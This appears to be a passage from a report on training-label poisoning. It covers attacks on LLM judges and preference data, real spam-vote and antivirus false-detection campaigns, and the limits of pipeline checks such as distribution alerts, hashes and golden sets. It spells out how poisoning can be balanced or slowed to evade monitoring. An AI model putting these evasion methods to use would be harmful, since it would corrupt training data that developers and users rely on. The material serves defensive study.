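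An attacker can create such a bias without editing any labels. A judge usually follows a written rubric, and *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes ways to reword the rubric that shift the judge's choices in one subject area while its scores on standard tests stay good. A model trained on those choices then learns the same shift. A flip budget is a poor measure of this attack, because one edit to the rubric can change any number of labels. Attackers can also poison the judge's own training data. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack called BadJudge, in which poisoning 1% of that data greatly inflated the scores of the attacker's model.

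A judge may pass on a preference unrelated to the answers it compares. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found some transfer through a judge's choices between pairs of answers. The effect was weak when the judge gave its verdict as text, and disappeared when the judge was a neutral model that had only been instructed to have the bias. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer through a judge's scores. The researchers gave the judge a favourite animal and had it score another model's lists of invented words or numbers, then measured whether that model's preferences moved towards the animal. Rereading the lists would not expose a wrong score, because such lists have no correct score.

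## Attacks recorded on working services

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the wrong labels themselves and could measure their effect. Records of real attacks are less complete. The best-documented attacks come from webmail and antivirus software, which both depend on judgements from outsiders.

### How a click becomes a label

*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google used its customers' clicks to filter email. Gmail users could click "Report Spam" on a message in the inbox or "Not Spam" on one in the spam folder. Google used these clicks and the filter's own decisions to count the spam and legitimate messages from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), and give the source a reputation score. It immediately labeled messages from sources with a very low score as spam.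 The clicks also provided training labels for a classifier that looked at the features of each message.

A false vote could have a lasting effect because the filter's own decisions count towards the sender's reputation score. If enough false "Not Spam" votes raise that score, the filter will accept more of the sender's mail, and each accepted message will count in the sender's favour.

Correct labels are scarce even without an attack, because many people rarely or never click either button. Suppose a new spam campaign reaches 100,000 inboxes and 2% of the recipients report it, producing 2,000 correct labels. If Google treated the other 98,000 messages as legitimate because nobody had complained, 98% of the campaign's labels would be wrong. Taylor and colleagues warn of this danger and mention several rules of thumb for choosing training messages to reduce it.

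The shortage of labels is worse in the spam folder, which many users rarely check. Users also label only the filter's mistakes, so nobody confirms that a blocked message was spam. A spammer who controls some of the receiving accounts may therefore cast almost all the human votes on a blocked campaign. As with the fake invoices, the attacker only has to outweigh the other labels on those messages.

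Google could have collected more labels by sorting the spam folder so that the most doubtful messages were easy to find, but Taylor and colleagues explain that this would also have shown spammers how close their test messages came to getting through. A spam campaign can change its content and senders within hours. To keep up, the filter has to learn from few examples, so a few false votes may be enough to mislead it.

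Spammers already had the accounts they needed for voting. According to Taylor and colleagues, they used programs to open thousands of accounts to send spam from, and got people to solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Some of these people were paid, while others solved the puzzles to reach a website they wanted to see, unaware that they were helping spammers.

### Microsoft's suit over Hotmail votes

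In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several other people and companies in a federal court in Seattle. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts on Hotmail, its webmail service, and hired people to mark the defendants' spam as legitimate. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, John Scarrow, Microsoft's general manager of safety services, called the scheme one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail.

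Microsoft (2010) explained on a staff blog how this could work. Clicks on the spam button train Hotmail's SmartScreen filter, though changing a decision takes many clicks. A spammer could send a message to accounts they controlled, where it would land in the junk folder, and have workers mark it as "Not Spam". Once the filter had learned to accept the message, the spammer could send it to everyone else. The employee who wrote the post had only read about the case, so the post gives an informed explanation without measuring what happened to the filter.

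Microsoft also accused the defendants of joining two of its programmes for bulk senders under false pretences to obtain detailed data about their own mail (Claburn, 2010, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*). One of the programmes, Smart Network Data Services, gives the owner of a range of IP addresses figures such as the volume of mail sent from them and the rate of complaints, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A spammer could use such figures to check whether false votes were working, much as white-box attackers in some experiments inspect the model after each step.

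The alleged scheme was large but cheap. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* cites the complaint's figure of up to 200,000 messages a day moved from junk folders to inboxes. Spread over two million accounts, that is one message per account every ten days, so limiting how often each account could vote would hardly have slowed the scheme. Claburn adds that a website named in the suit offered to solve CAPTCHAs for $2 per thousand, and that one defendant allegedly sold ready-made Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, two million accounts would cost $30,000, plus the wages of the people who did the clicking.

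The number of accounts is plausible for Hotmail at the time. *BotGraph* describes a detection system that found more than 26 million accounts created by bots (programs that act automatically) in two months of Hotmail logs. The logs covered over 500 million users, so bots had created roughly one account in twenty. This finding doesn't show that any of these accounts belonged to the defendants or cast votes.

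Microsoft also alleged in its complaint that an associate of Mizhen contacted the company and argued that the messages could not be spam because so many people had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages, MediaPost reported. In that part of the alleged scheme, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as, or perhaps instead of, the trained filter, so even a learning algorithm that tolerated wrong labels perfectly would not have prevented it.

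These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. The published accounts of the suit date from the days after Microsoft filed it, and reports of its outcome are hard to find. Microsoft had also sued Mizhen in 2003 over spam sent to Hotmail users. Mizhen settled that case by paying $2 million and promising to stop spamming them. The settlement was not a court finding and did not concern the voting scheme.

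Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) pointed out that many filters learned from users' clicks and warned their developers to expect this kind of abuse. The clicks could change a filter's word statistics, as in the naive Bayes example, or its lists of blocked and approved senders.

### Votes from hijacked accounts

A year later, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) published evidence in *Spam or ham?* that false voting was widespread. They analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and named the practice a "vote gaming attack". In their model, a spammer uses bots to control many compromised accounts. The bots send spam from these accounts and vote "not spam" on spam that the accounts receive. The provider then records that spam as legitimate, so the IP addresses that sent it can keep sending for longer. As in the pseudospam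 experiment on SpamBayes, the attacker also writes the messages, so these are label flips only in NIST's broader sense.

Ramachandran and colleagues argue that the detection methods of the time, including clustering techniques designed to find spam-sending bots, could not find the voting accounts. An account that mostly votes may send too little spam for these methods to detect, and a hijacked account can have a long history of normal use. Looking up the sender's IP address is not much help either. In his 2011 dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran found that lists of known bad IP addresses could not keep up with spam from previously unseen addresses.

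The researchers instead looked for accounts that behaved alike. One bot can imitate an ordinary user, but a spammer needs many accounts to vote for the same mail, and this coordination is hard to hide. The researchers' method clustered accounts and was efficient enough to run on the provider's huge volume of votes.

A simplified example, which is not the study's own method, shows why coordinated accounts stand out. Suppose the spam folders contain mail from 10,000 senders, and each honest user picks five of them at random and marks their messages as not spam. The chance that two users have three or more senders in common is about 6 in 10 billion. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so around 300 pairs would match by chance. But a thousand accounts that all marked mail from the same senders would almost certainly be under common control. Real users don't choose at random, and thousands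 of them may mark the same popular newsletter as not spam, so a detector has to distinguish them from accounts under common control.

The method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17% and describe the method as nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering techniques.

The number of innocent people affected depends on what the 0.17% is a share of. If it is the share of flagged accounts that were innocent, the method wrongly flagged about 1,900. A false-positive rate more often means the share of all innocent accounts that a method flags. For a provider with 100 million innocent voters, that would be 170,000 accounts, or about 15% of everyone flagged. Neither figure includes the hostile accounts that escaped, which are much harder to count because nobody has a complete list of them.

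The study is still stronger evidence than the lawsuit that false voting happened on a large scale, because it uses a provider's own records of votes rather than one party's claims about another. But it counts accounts, so it cannot show how much extra spam reached inboxes.

### Attempts to mislead Gmail's filter

Spammers were still trying the same approach years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls the practice "model skewing" because the attackers are trying to move the classifier's decision boundary.

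Bursztein gives no figure for how far any of these attempts moved the boundary. Even if one did change a classifier, the spam might not have got through. Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other components that Google kept secret, so if one component accepted a message, another could still stop it. But the reputation system and the classifiers may learn from the same votes, in which case false votes could weaken several components at once.

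Google could have measured the effect by training the filter twice, once with the suspicious votes and once without, and comparing the two versions on messages whose labels its staff had checked. Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one to measure such effects. But spammers could learn from a published result how many votes they needed, and Bursztein advises services to give attackers as little feedback as possible. The lack of public figures is therefore weak evidence about whether the attacks worked.

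Spammers' persistence is a little more informative. Those who run large voting campaigns year after year presumably expect a return, and they can check whether test messages arrive, though they could be mistaken. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. That figure is gross revenue, and false voting was only one of many ways to get past a filter, so it is a loose upper limit on what the technique could be worth.

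A count of known attacks is also incomplete, because a service can only count the attacks it notices. A sudden flood of "not spam" votes is easy to see on a chart, but a smaller campaign concentrated on one sender might do more harm per vote and go unnoticed.

People also supply false feedback to get legitimate content blocked or demoted. Bursztein describes a group of users of the web forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower CNN's app in app store rankings. A rating becomes a training label only if a model learns from it, but the episode shows that money is not the only motive. Other people want to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein also often saw attackers give fake approval to someone else's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get an innocent person punished. The person who benefits from false labels may therefore not be the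 one who supplied them.

### False detections that spread between antivirus companies

Outsiders can seldom see how false labels change a spam filter's results. Antivirus software is easier to observe because the website VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through dozens of companies' scanners and displays every verdict. It also sends files to companies whose scanners may have missed something, so an antivirus company can learn from its competitors' labels and copy their mistakes.

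In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to label it as malicious, and then uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners detected the file as malware. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, describes how the company repeated the test on a larger scale. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over the following days. After ten days other companies were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

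This is close to a label flip in the strict sense, since only the verdicts were false. The ten files without false detections could have served as a control group. If other scanners had not flagged them, that would have been good evidence that the false labels caused the detections. Kaspersky's post doesn't give a result for those ten files. Kaspersky acknowledges that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules that flag suspicious-looking files.

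Kaspersky blamed the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus software. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so the testers relied partly on other scanners to decide which were malicious. A company that correctly marked a harmless file as safe could lose points because its competitors had flagged it. In effect, the test set contained the same wrong labels as the products being tested, and companies scored better by reproducing them.

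ESET, a rival whose scanner had not flagged any of the files, published several objections on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, in February 2010.

- Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files, so "up to 14" overstated how widely the false labels had spread.
- At least one company had marked the files only as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner, which might be a reasonable temporary warning.
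- A VirusTotal report records a single moment. A company might flag a file on another's word and withdraw the detection after an analyst had examined it.
- VirusTotal runs scanners in a form that can behave differently from the products that customers install.

Kaspersky wanted tests that ran live threats against the whole product instead of scanning stored files. ESET also disagreed with this remedy, replying that the real problem was the failure to check samples, which would make either kind of test misleading.

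The objections weaken the headline figure but do not fully explain the result. Heuristics might account for a few detections, but they are very unlikely to explain why other companies flagged all ten of the harmless files that Kaspersky had mislabelled. Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET soon wrote jointly, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all the major points, including that false detections could spread from one company to another and seriously bias comparative tests.

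A journalist had apparently found that at least two scanners also flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET raised the possibility that some company had derived a general rule from the false detections. If so, the wrong labels had affected a file that nobody had mislabelled, just as flipped training labels affect new inputs. But two scanners and one program are thin evidence, and an earlier rule could have caused both sets of detections.

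### From a scanner's verdict to a training label

A false detection can also become a wrong label in researchers' data when they use VirusTotal to label files. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues reviewed 115 research papers published from 2008 to 2018 that used the service. Of the 93 that explained how they turned the verdicts into labels, 50 counted a file as malicious if even one scanner flagged it. Under that rule, Kaspersky's ten false detections would have produced ten wrong labels before any other company copied them.

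Requiring several scanners to agree gives some protection, but less if the scanners copy one another. Fifteen papers required at least five detections. The most widely copied of Kaspersky's files had up to 15 detections, including Kaspersky's own, so it would have passed that threshold. Zhu and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 scanners on more than 14,000 files for over a year. They found groups of scanners with nearly identical verdicts, and individual scanners whose verdicts were very likely influenced by those of others.

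ESET's point about timing also applies here, because 104 of the 115 papers used verdicts from a single moment. If a company flags a harmless file on Monday and corrects the mistake on Friday, a data set built on Wednesday will keep the wrong label indefinitely, and any classifier trained on it will learn from that label.

### The 2015 allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters published claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly tricked competitors into flagging harmless files over more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying the company's work.

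In a statement to SecurityWeek, Kaspersky called the accusations false and described the former employees as disgruntled. It acknowledged only the 2010 experiment, which it had made public at the time. It also said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded doctored files to VirusTotal and caused false detections at several companies.

There is good reason to believe someone carried out such attacks. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, a Kaspersky competitor, said Symantec had investigated them but had not found who was responsible, and that Kaspersky was not among its suspects. According to Kaspersky, antivirus companies also met privately in Berlin in 2013 to discuss the incidents. The evidence about who was responsible is much weaker. The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, according to the Reuters text quoted in Schneier on Security's *Did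 Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, so outsiders had little to check. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin doubted that a security company would take the risk, because the benefit would be marginal unless the false detection hit a really important file. He confirmed that false alarms used to spread quickly from product to product, but thought the problem had eased in the previous year or two.

Unlike the 2010 experiment, the alleged method used a correct label. The former employees described inserting malicious code into a common, important program and uploading the result anonymously. If the altered file looked enough like the original, a competitor's software might start flagging both. An analyst who rechecked the altered file's label would have found nothing to correct, because the file was malicious. The software made the mistake when it extended that label to the harmless original. In this respect the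 method is closer to clean-label poisoning than to label flipping. A company could detect it by running each update on important, known-good programs before releasing it.

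## Routine pipeline checks and what they miss

Labels pass through a series of steps, called a pipeline, from labeling to the use of a trained model, and developers can run checks at each step. Most of these checks compare data or a model with expected values or an earlier version. For example, they compare a column with a list of allowed values or a new model with the previous one. Few compare a label with its example, so a flipped label can get through if everything else looks normal.

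### Format and allowed values

TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) is a free tool for checking data before training. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the developer supplies a schema that lists the columns that must be present, the type of value in each, how often a value may be missing, and which values are allowed. In the documentation's example, a few rows in a table of payments have the payment type "Prcard". That value is not on the allowed list, so TFDV reports it as an unexpected value in less than 1% of the rows.

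TFDV checks the label like any other column. It would catch a label misspelled as "spma", an empty label, or a number where a word should be, but not a spam email labelled "not spam", because that is an allowed value. A label flip replaces one allowed value with another, so this check misses every flip unless the new label is mistyped.

TFDV can also draft the schema from existing data. TensorFlow's guide calls this draft "best-effort" and says users are expected to review it, since a wrong value already in the data could end up on the list of allowed values.

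A stricter rule could check the label against another column. For example, a bank might reject the label "legitimate" for any payment it later refunded as fraud. This would catch flips that contradict the refund records, but most examples have no second record of the right answer, which is usually why someone has to label them.

### The share of each label

TFDV can also compare two batches of data, such as Monday's and Tuesday's. It calculates how much each value's share of a column has changed and raises an alert if the largest change exceeds a threshold. The documentation uses a threshold of 0.01, or one percentage point. In its example, the share of payments made in cash differs by 4.4 points between two data sets, which triggers an alert.

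This check, when applied to labels, catches a large attack that flips them in one direction. The table uses the earlier training set of 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, where 45 of the 200 contain the word "invoice".

| Labels flipped | Messages labelled spam | "Invoice" messages labelled spam | Alert at one point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40 of 45 | No |
| 30 spam messages with "invoice" | 35% | 10 of 45 | Yes |
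| The same 30, plus 30 legitimate messages without "invoice" | 50% | 10 of 45 | No |

In the last row, the attacker flips equal numbers of labels in both directions, so the proportions don't change. The damage to "invoice" is the same as before, because only 10 of the 45 messages with that word still have the label "spam". Balancing the flips doubles their number, and the 30 extra wrong labels may do further harm.

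In preference data, an attacker can flip labels without taking extra steps to keep the label shares steady. If the two answers appear in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" each make up about half of the labels. Swapping the winner changes about as many labels from A to B as from B to A, so the shares stay close to 50% however many labels the attacker flips.

Checks on label shares can also miss small attacks. Flipping 0.6% of the labels can't change any label's share by more than 0.6 points, yet it was enough for the FLIP backdoor to work on 95% of trucks with the corner-patch trigger. With 3% of the labels flipped, mostly from "truck" to "deer", the share of "truck" labels would have fallen by more than two points, and a developer comparing the labels with a clean copy would have seen an alert.

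TFDV can calculate the same statistics for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a value. A slice of the messages that contain "invoice" would reveal both attacks in the table, since the share labelled spam falls from 89% to 22%. But the developer has to think of that slice in advance, and small slices vary a lot by chance. With 45 such messages a day, the share labelled spam would typically change by nearly 7 points from one day to the next even without an attack. A one-point threshold would raise alerts almost daily, and a threshold high enough to avoid them would miss smaller attacks.

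An alert does not show its cause either. The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes probably come from data drift, the natural change of data over time, while sudden, large ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak, since one of the guidance's own examples of drift, a column that switches from miles to kilometres, would happen overnight. An attacker who knows the rule can also change the labels slowly. Shifting them by 0.9 points a day would never trigger an alert set for a one-point change from the previous day, but the total shift after ten days would be 9 points. Also comparing each day with a fixed reference would catch this, although drift would eventually trigger the same alert.

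### Hashes, signatures and origin records

Once the labels are final, a developer can detect later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single label produces a completely different code. The developer records the hash, recalculates it before training, and stops if the two don't match. An attacker who can edit both the file and the recorded hash could replace them together, so the NSA also recommends digital signatures, which only someone with a secret key can create but anyone can verify.

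*Poisoned Acoustics* describes such a system for the recordings of vehicles.

1. For each recording, the system combines its identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and spectrogram, and hashes the result.
2. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
3. The developer signs the root and can publish it in a log that nobody can rewrite.
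4. The training program recalculates the root from the data and refuses to start if it differs.

Flipping any label changes the tree's root hash. Proving that one recording and its label belong to the signed set of 9,600 takes only about 14 hashes.

A hash can detect a flipped label only if it covers the label. Some large image collections consist only of web addresses and captions, and the NSA warns that anyone can buy an expired address and replace the picture there. For one collection, $60 would buy enough expired addresses for an effective attack. This is the reverse of a label flip, because the picture changes while the caption stays the same. The NSA recommends storing a hash of each picture, which would detect the replacement but not a changed caption.

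A hash check only detects labels changed after the file was hashed. Suppose an annotator labels 48 trucks as cars on Monday, the developer hashes the file on Tuesday, and an intruder flips another 48 labels on Wednesday. The check before training finds a mismatch, and the developer restores Tuesday's copy. This removes the intruder's flips but keeps the annotator's, and the file with Monday's 48 wrong labels will pass every later check.

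*Poisoned Acoustics* concludes that cryptographic protection of the pipeline is the only reliable defence. It overlooks that a compromised annotation company, one of the attackers it considers, could sign its own false labels.

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. It can reveal data from an unexpected source. After an attack, a developer who discovers that one supplier's labels are false can use it to find and remove the rest of that supplier's labels. But it cannot show that a label from a known supplier is correct. The NSA guidance similarly notes that content credentials, a kind of signed provenance record for media files, don't on their own show whether the content is true.

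### Edit logs and access limits

Labels also change when people correct mistakes. A hash shows only that the file has changed, while an edit log records who changed which label, when, and the old and new values. The NSA recommends a log whose entries no one can alter or delete, with every change signed by the person who made it.

Such a log makes some attacks easy to find. If someone carried out the 1,500-flip version of FLIP by editing stored labels, about 1,200 of the entries would show a change to "deer", nearly all of them probably from "truck". Honest corrections would hardly ever be so one-sided. The log would also show whether one account had made all the changes, though the attacker may have used a colleague's stolen password.

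A label that was wrong from the start leaves no suspicious entry in the log, only a normal first label from an authorised person. False votes from webmail users also appear as normal entries. A log helps only if someone reads it or writes a program to search it for unusual patterns.

Access limits reduce the number of labels any one person can change. In the traffic-sound experiment, the attacker flipped 48 of about 182 truck labels. If ten annotators had divided the recordings at random, each would have seen about 18 trucks, so at least three would have had to work together to flip 48 labels. Dividing the work this way would not stop a database administrator who can edit every label. NIST says access controls can help reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, but it calls such attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

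### Caps on each contributor

Services that learn from their users can't restrict labelling to a few trusted people. Bursztein, writing about Google's experience with abuse, recommends that such services limit each contributor's influence, compare every new classifier with the previous one, and test it on a "golden" data set before release.

The first safeguard is meant to keep a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. If the second report counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 100 reports from one account would count as about five.

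This works against one very active account, but not against a scheme with millions of accounts, like the one alleged at Hotmail. Bursztein also writes that limiting how often each account or address can act encourages attackers to create fake accounts and hijack computers. He considers such limits a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses. A cap therefore raises the price of an attack by an amount that depends on how hard it is to open an account.

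A cap on a contributor's share of the whole data set can also be too loose to protect a small group of messages. Suppose a service has 100,000 labelled messages and allows 100 per account, which is 0.1%. A fake-invoice campaign might make up only 150 of those messages. One account could then relabel 76 of them, a majority, without reaching its limit. To prevent this, the service would need a second cap on each account's share of the votes about any one sender or campaign.

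### Comparing the new model with the old

Bursztein's second safeguard is to compare the newly trained classifier with the old one. In a "dark launch", a service runs both on the same live traffic but acts only on the old one's predictions. It can also try the new classifier on a fraction of its users or run it on past data. Comparing the two sets of predictions requires no labels, so flipped labels can't distort the comparison.

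Suppose a traffic system classifies 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 270 are trucks. The old classifier recognises 80% of the trucks, and the new, poisoned one recognises only 4%. About 200 vehicles, or 2% of the traffic, will therefore change from "truck" to "car". Two healthy models could easily disagree on 2% of vehicles, so the total might not seem alarming. Sorting the disagreements by type would show that an unusual number went from "truck" to "car".

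The comparison doesn't show which classifier is right. If the new filter accepts a company's newsletters that the old one blocked, it may have learned from false votes or corrected an old mistake. Someone has to look at a sample of the messages to find out.

Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's misses some attacks. The first version of a model has no predecessor to compare it with, and if the labels were already wrong when the old model was trained, both models may make the same mistakes. A backdoor changes no answers until its trigger appears in the traffic. Gradual attacks also get through, as they do with checks on label proportions. If the service investigates only when more than 1% of the answers change, an attacker could alter 0.5% of them at each weekly update.

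### A trusted set

The golden data set in Bursztein's third safeguard is a trusted set, a small collection of examples with checked and protected labels. It should contain both known attacks and normal content, and a new classifier must classify it accurately before release. Wrong labels elsewhere in the data don't affect its labels, so it can catch flips that every earlier check missed, including those made before the data was hashed.

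This process can detect a loss of quality only on the kinds of input the set contains, although Bursztein writes that it will ensure that a service detects a significant loss before it affects users. If a developer picks 500 messages at random and the attacker targets a group that makes up 0.1% of the mail, there is a 61% chance that the set contains no messages from that group. Developers can add rare but important groups, such as fake invoices, but they have to guess which ones an attacker would choose. A general collection is unlikely to include the one email that a targeted attack is meant to block, or a trigger that only the attacker knows.

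The golden set also has to stay secret and up to date. Attackers who knew its contents could avoid harming the filter's performance on those examples. Spam also changes so quickly that last year's messages are a poor test of how a filter handles this week's.

### Held-out accuracy

The most familiar check is accuracy on held-out test examples. According to NIST, standard performance measures usually reveal indiscriminate attacks because these attacks greatly reduce a model's performance. NIST adds that detecting them this late may be less desirable than preventing them, since the developer has already trained the model.

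Overall accuracy is much worse at revealing an attack on one class. Suppose trucks make up a share β of the test set, the original model recognises a share *a* of them, and the poisoned model recognises a share *a*′. If the model's accuracy on all other vehicles is unchanged, then

fall in overall accuracy = β(*a* − *a*′)

The shares *a* and *a*′ both lie between 0 and 1, so the fall can't exceed β. If trucks are 2.7% of the test set, even a model that misses every truck loses at most 2.7 points. In the example above, where recognition falls from 80% to 4%, the loss is about 2.1 points.

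*Poisoned Acoustics* presents this bound and says that it holds for any architecture or attack method. This claim is too strong, because the bound depends on the other classes being unharmed. If trams made up 6.3% of the test set and the flips also reduced their recognition from 80% to 40%, accuracy would fall by another 2.5 points, for a total of about 4.6. The paper also defines β as the class's share of the training data, but it should be the share of the test set, because accuracy is an average over the test set. The paper's definition works only if the class has the same share in both.

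A developer can therefore make the attack more visible by testing on equal numbers of all six vehicle types. Trucks would then make up a sixth of the examples, and misclassifying them could lower overall accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. Reporting accuracy separately for each class is simpler, and *Poisoned Acoustics* lists it as a check that catches label flips. When the damage is severe, this check needs few examples. If a model normally recognises 80% of trucks, the chance that it would recognise at most one truck in a sample of ten by bad luck is about 4 in a million.

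Averages hide harm within a class in the same way. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and fake invoices from one supplier make up 1% of the mail. They are 2% of the spam, so missing all of them lowers a filter's accuracy on spam by at most 2 percentage points.

All this assumes that the test labels are correct. Developers often label one pool of examples and divide it at random into training and test sets, so wrong labels end up in both. The table shows how this can affect a comparison between two models. Model A recognises 24 of the 30 trucks in a test set of 1,000 vehicles and calls the other six cars. Model B calls all 30 trucks cars. Each model classifies 870 of the other 970 vehicles correctly.

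| Labels of the 30 test trucks | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy | Accuracy on vehicles labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 89.4% | 87.0% | A: 80%, B: 0% |
| 8 picked at random say "car" | about 88.9% | 87.8% | A: about 80%, B: 0% |
| All 30 say "car" | 87.6% | 90.0% | No such vehicles |

When all the truck labels are wrong, including those in the test set, a model that has learned the attacker's label scores higher than one that hasn't, so a developer who chose between them by test score would pick the poisoned model. Magazine tests of antivirus software had a similar problem.

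In the middle row, about a quarter of the truck labels are wrong, roughly the share in the traffic-sound experiment, and model A's overall accuracy is still about a point higher than model B's. Accuracy by class shows the damage clearly, because model B gets all 22 correctly labelled trucks wrong. Checking by class can therefore work even with a partly corrupted test set, but it fails when the attacker flips nearly all the labels in the affected group. If that group were a whole class, such as trucks, the developer would notice that the label had disappeared, but nothing would appear to be missing if it were a small group within a class, such as one supplier's fake invoices.

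### What organisations do

It is hard to find out how many organisations run these checks. Surveys have mostly covered awareness and access instead. *Poisoned Acoustics* calls overall accuracy the most commonly used safeguard but cites no evidence for this.

For an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would affect them most, more than chose any other attack. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already protected against such attacks.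 Such software can't verify that a truck is labelled correctly, so under that assumption nobody would check for flipped labels.

Other studies from those years found similar gaps in knowledge. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of four common types of attack, including poisoning. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied why companies don't deploy defences, and used one practitioner's explanation as their title, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*.

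More recent evidence on awareness is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, recruited around 2023, and ran six statistical tests, so some of the apparent links could be due to chance.

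In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked who can access training data, a more useful question for judging label flips. Of 271 practitioners, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. But at least 42% of those with closed data had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker could change such data at the source before the company collected it, and a hash made on arrival would then verify the altered version. Grosse and colleagues note that nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to public data.

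They also argue that researchers assume too much access. Most of the poisoning papers they considered let the attacker change 10–30% of the training data, which few of the practitioners' systems would have allowed. This criticism applies to attacks such as BadLabel, but much less to targeted attacks that need under 1% of the labels. The survey's main questions about access also concerned outsiders, whereas many label flips would come from employees, annotators or suppliers who already have permission to handle the data.

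Companies that sell security products report more alarming figures. IO, whose software helps firms comply with security rules, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and US in 2025, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. The survey relied on the managers' own judgement and covered every kind of poisoning, so it doesn't show how common label flipping is. The true figure for poisoning could be higher or lower, since organisations with weak checks would tend to miss attacks and those with strict checks might mistake honest errors for attacks.

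Many organisations may be a long way from keeping records of where their data came from. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was stored. An organisation that can't locate a file is unlikely to know who labelled its contents.

### What officials ask for

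The NSA and its partners published guidance on securing AI data in May 2025. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance recommends hashes, signatures, origin records, access controls and a log that nobody can rewrite, but it does not discuss label flipping separately. Most of these measures protect data after collection, so an organisation could follow them all and still train on an annotator's false labels.

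Some of the guidance's other advice works better against different kinds of poisoning. It suggests removing statistically unusual data points before training, but in a label flip the example itself is ordinary, so a program that looks only at the inputs can't detect the problem. Methods that compare each label with its example, which the next section examines, are more promising. The guidance also suggests outnumbering poisoned examples by adding more good data, such as slightly altered copies of existing examples. If a developer makes ten copies of every picture, each copy of a mislabelled truck will have the same wrong label, and the share of wrong labels won't change. Adding new, correctly labelled pictures of trucks would help more.

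NIST's 2025 document similarly recommends protecting against targeted poisoning with access controls, data cleaning and validation, and records of the data's origin and integrity. It presents them as ways to reduce some of the risk and cites a proof that no defence can fully prevent attacks on subpopulations.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to have measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data, but only "where appropriate". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, does not specify a particular check, so a provider has to decide whether its risks call for signed label files, a trusted set or something else.

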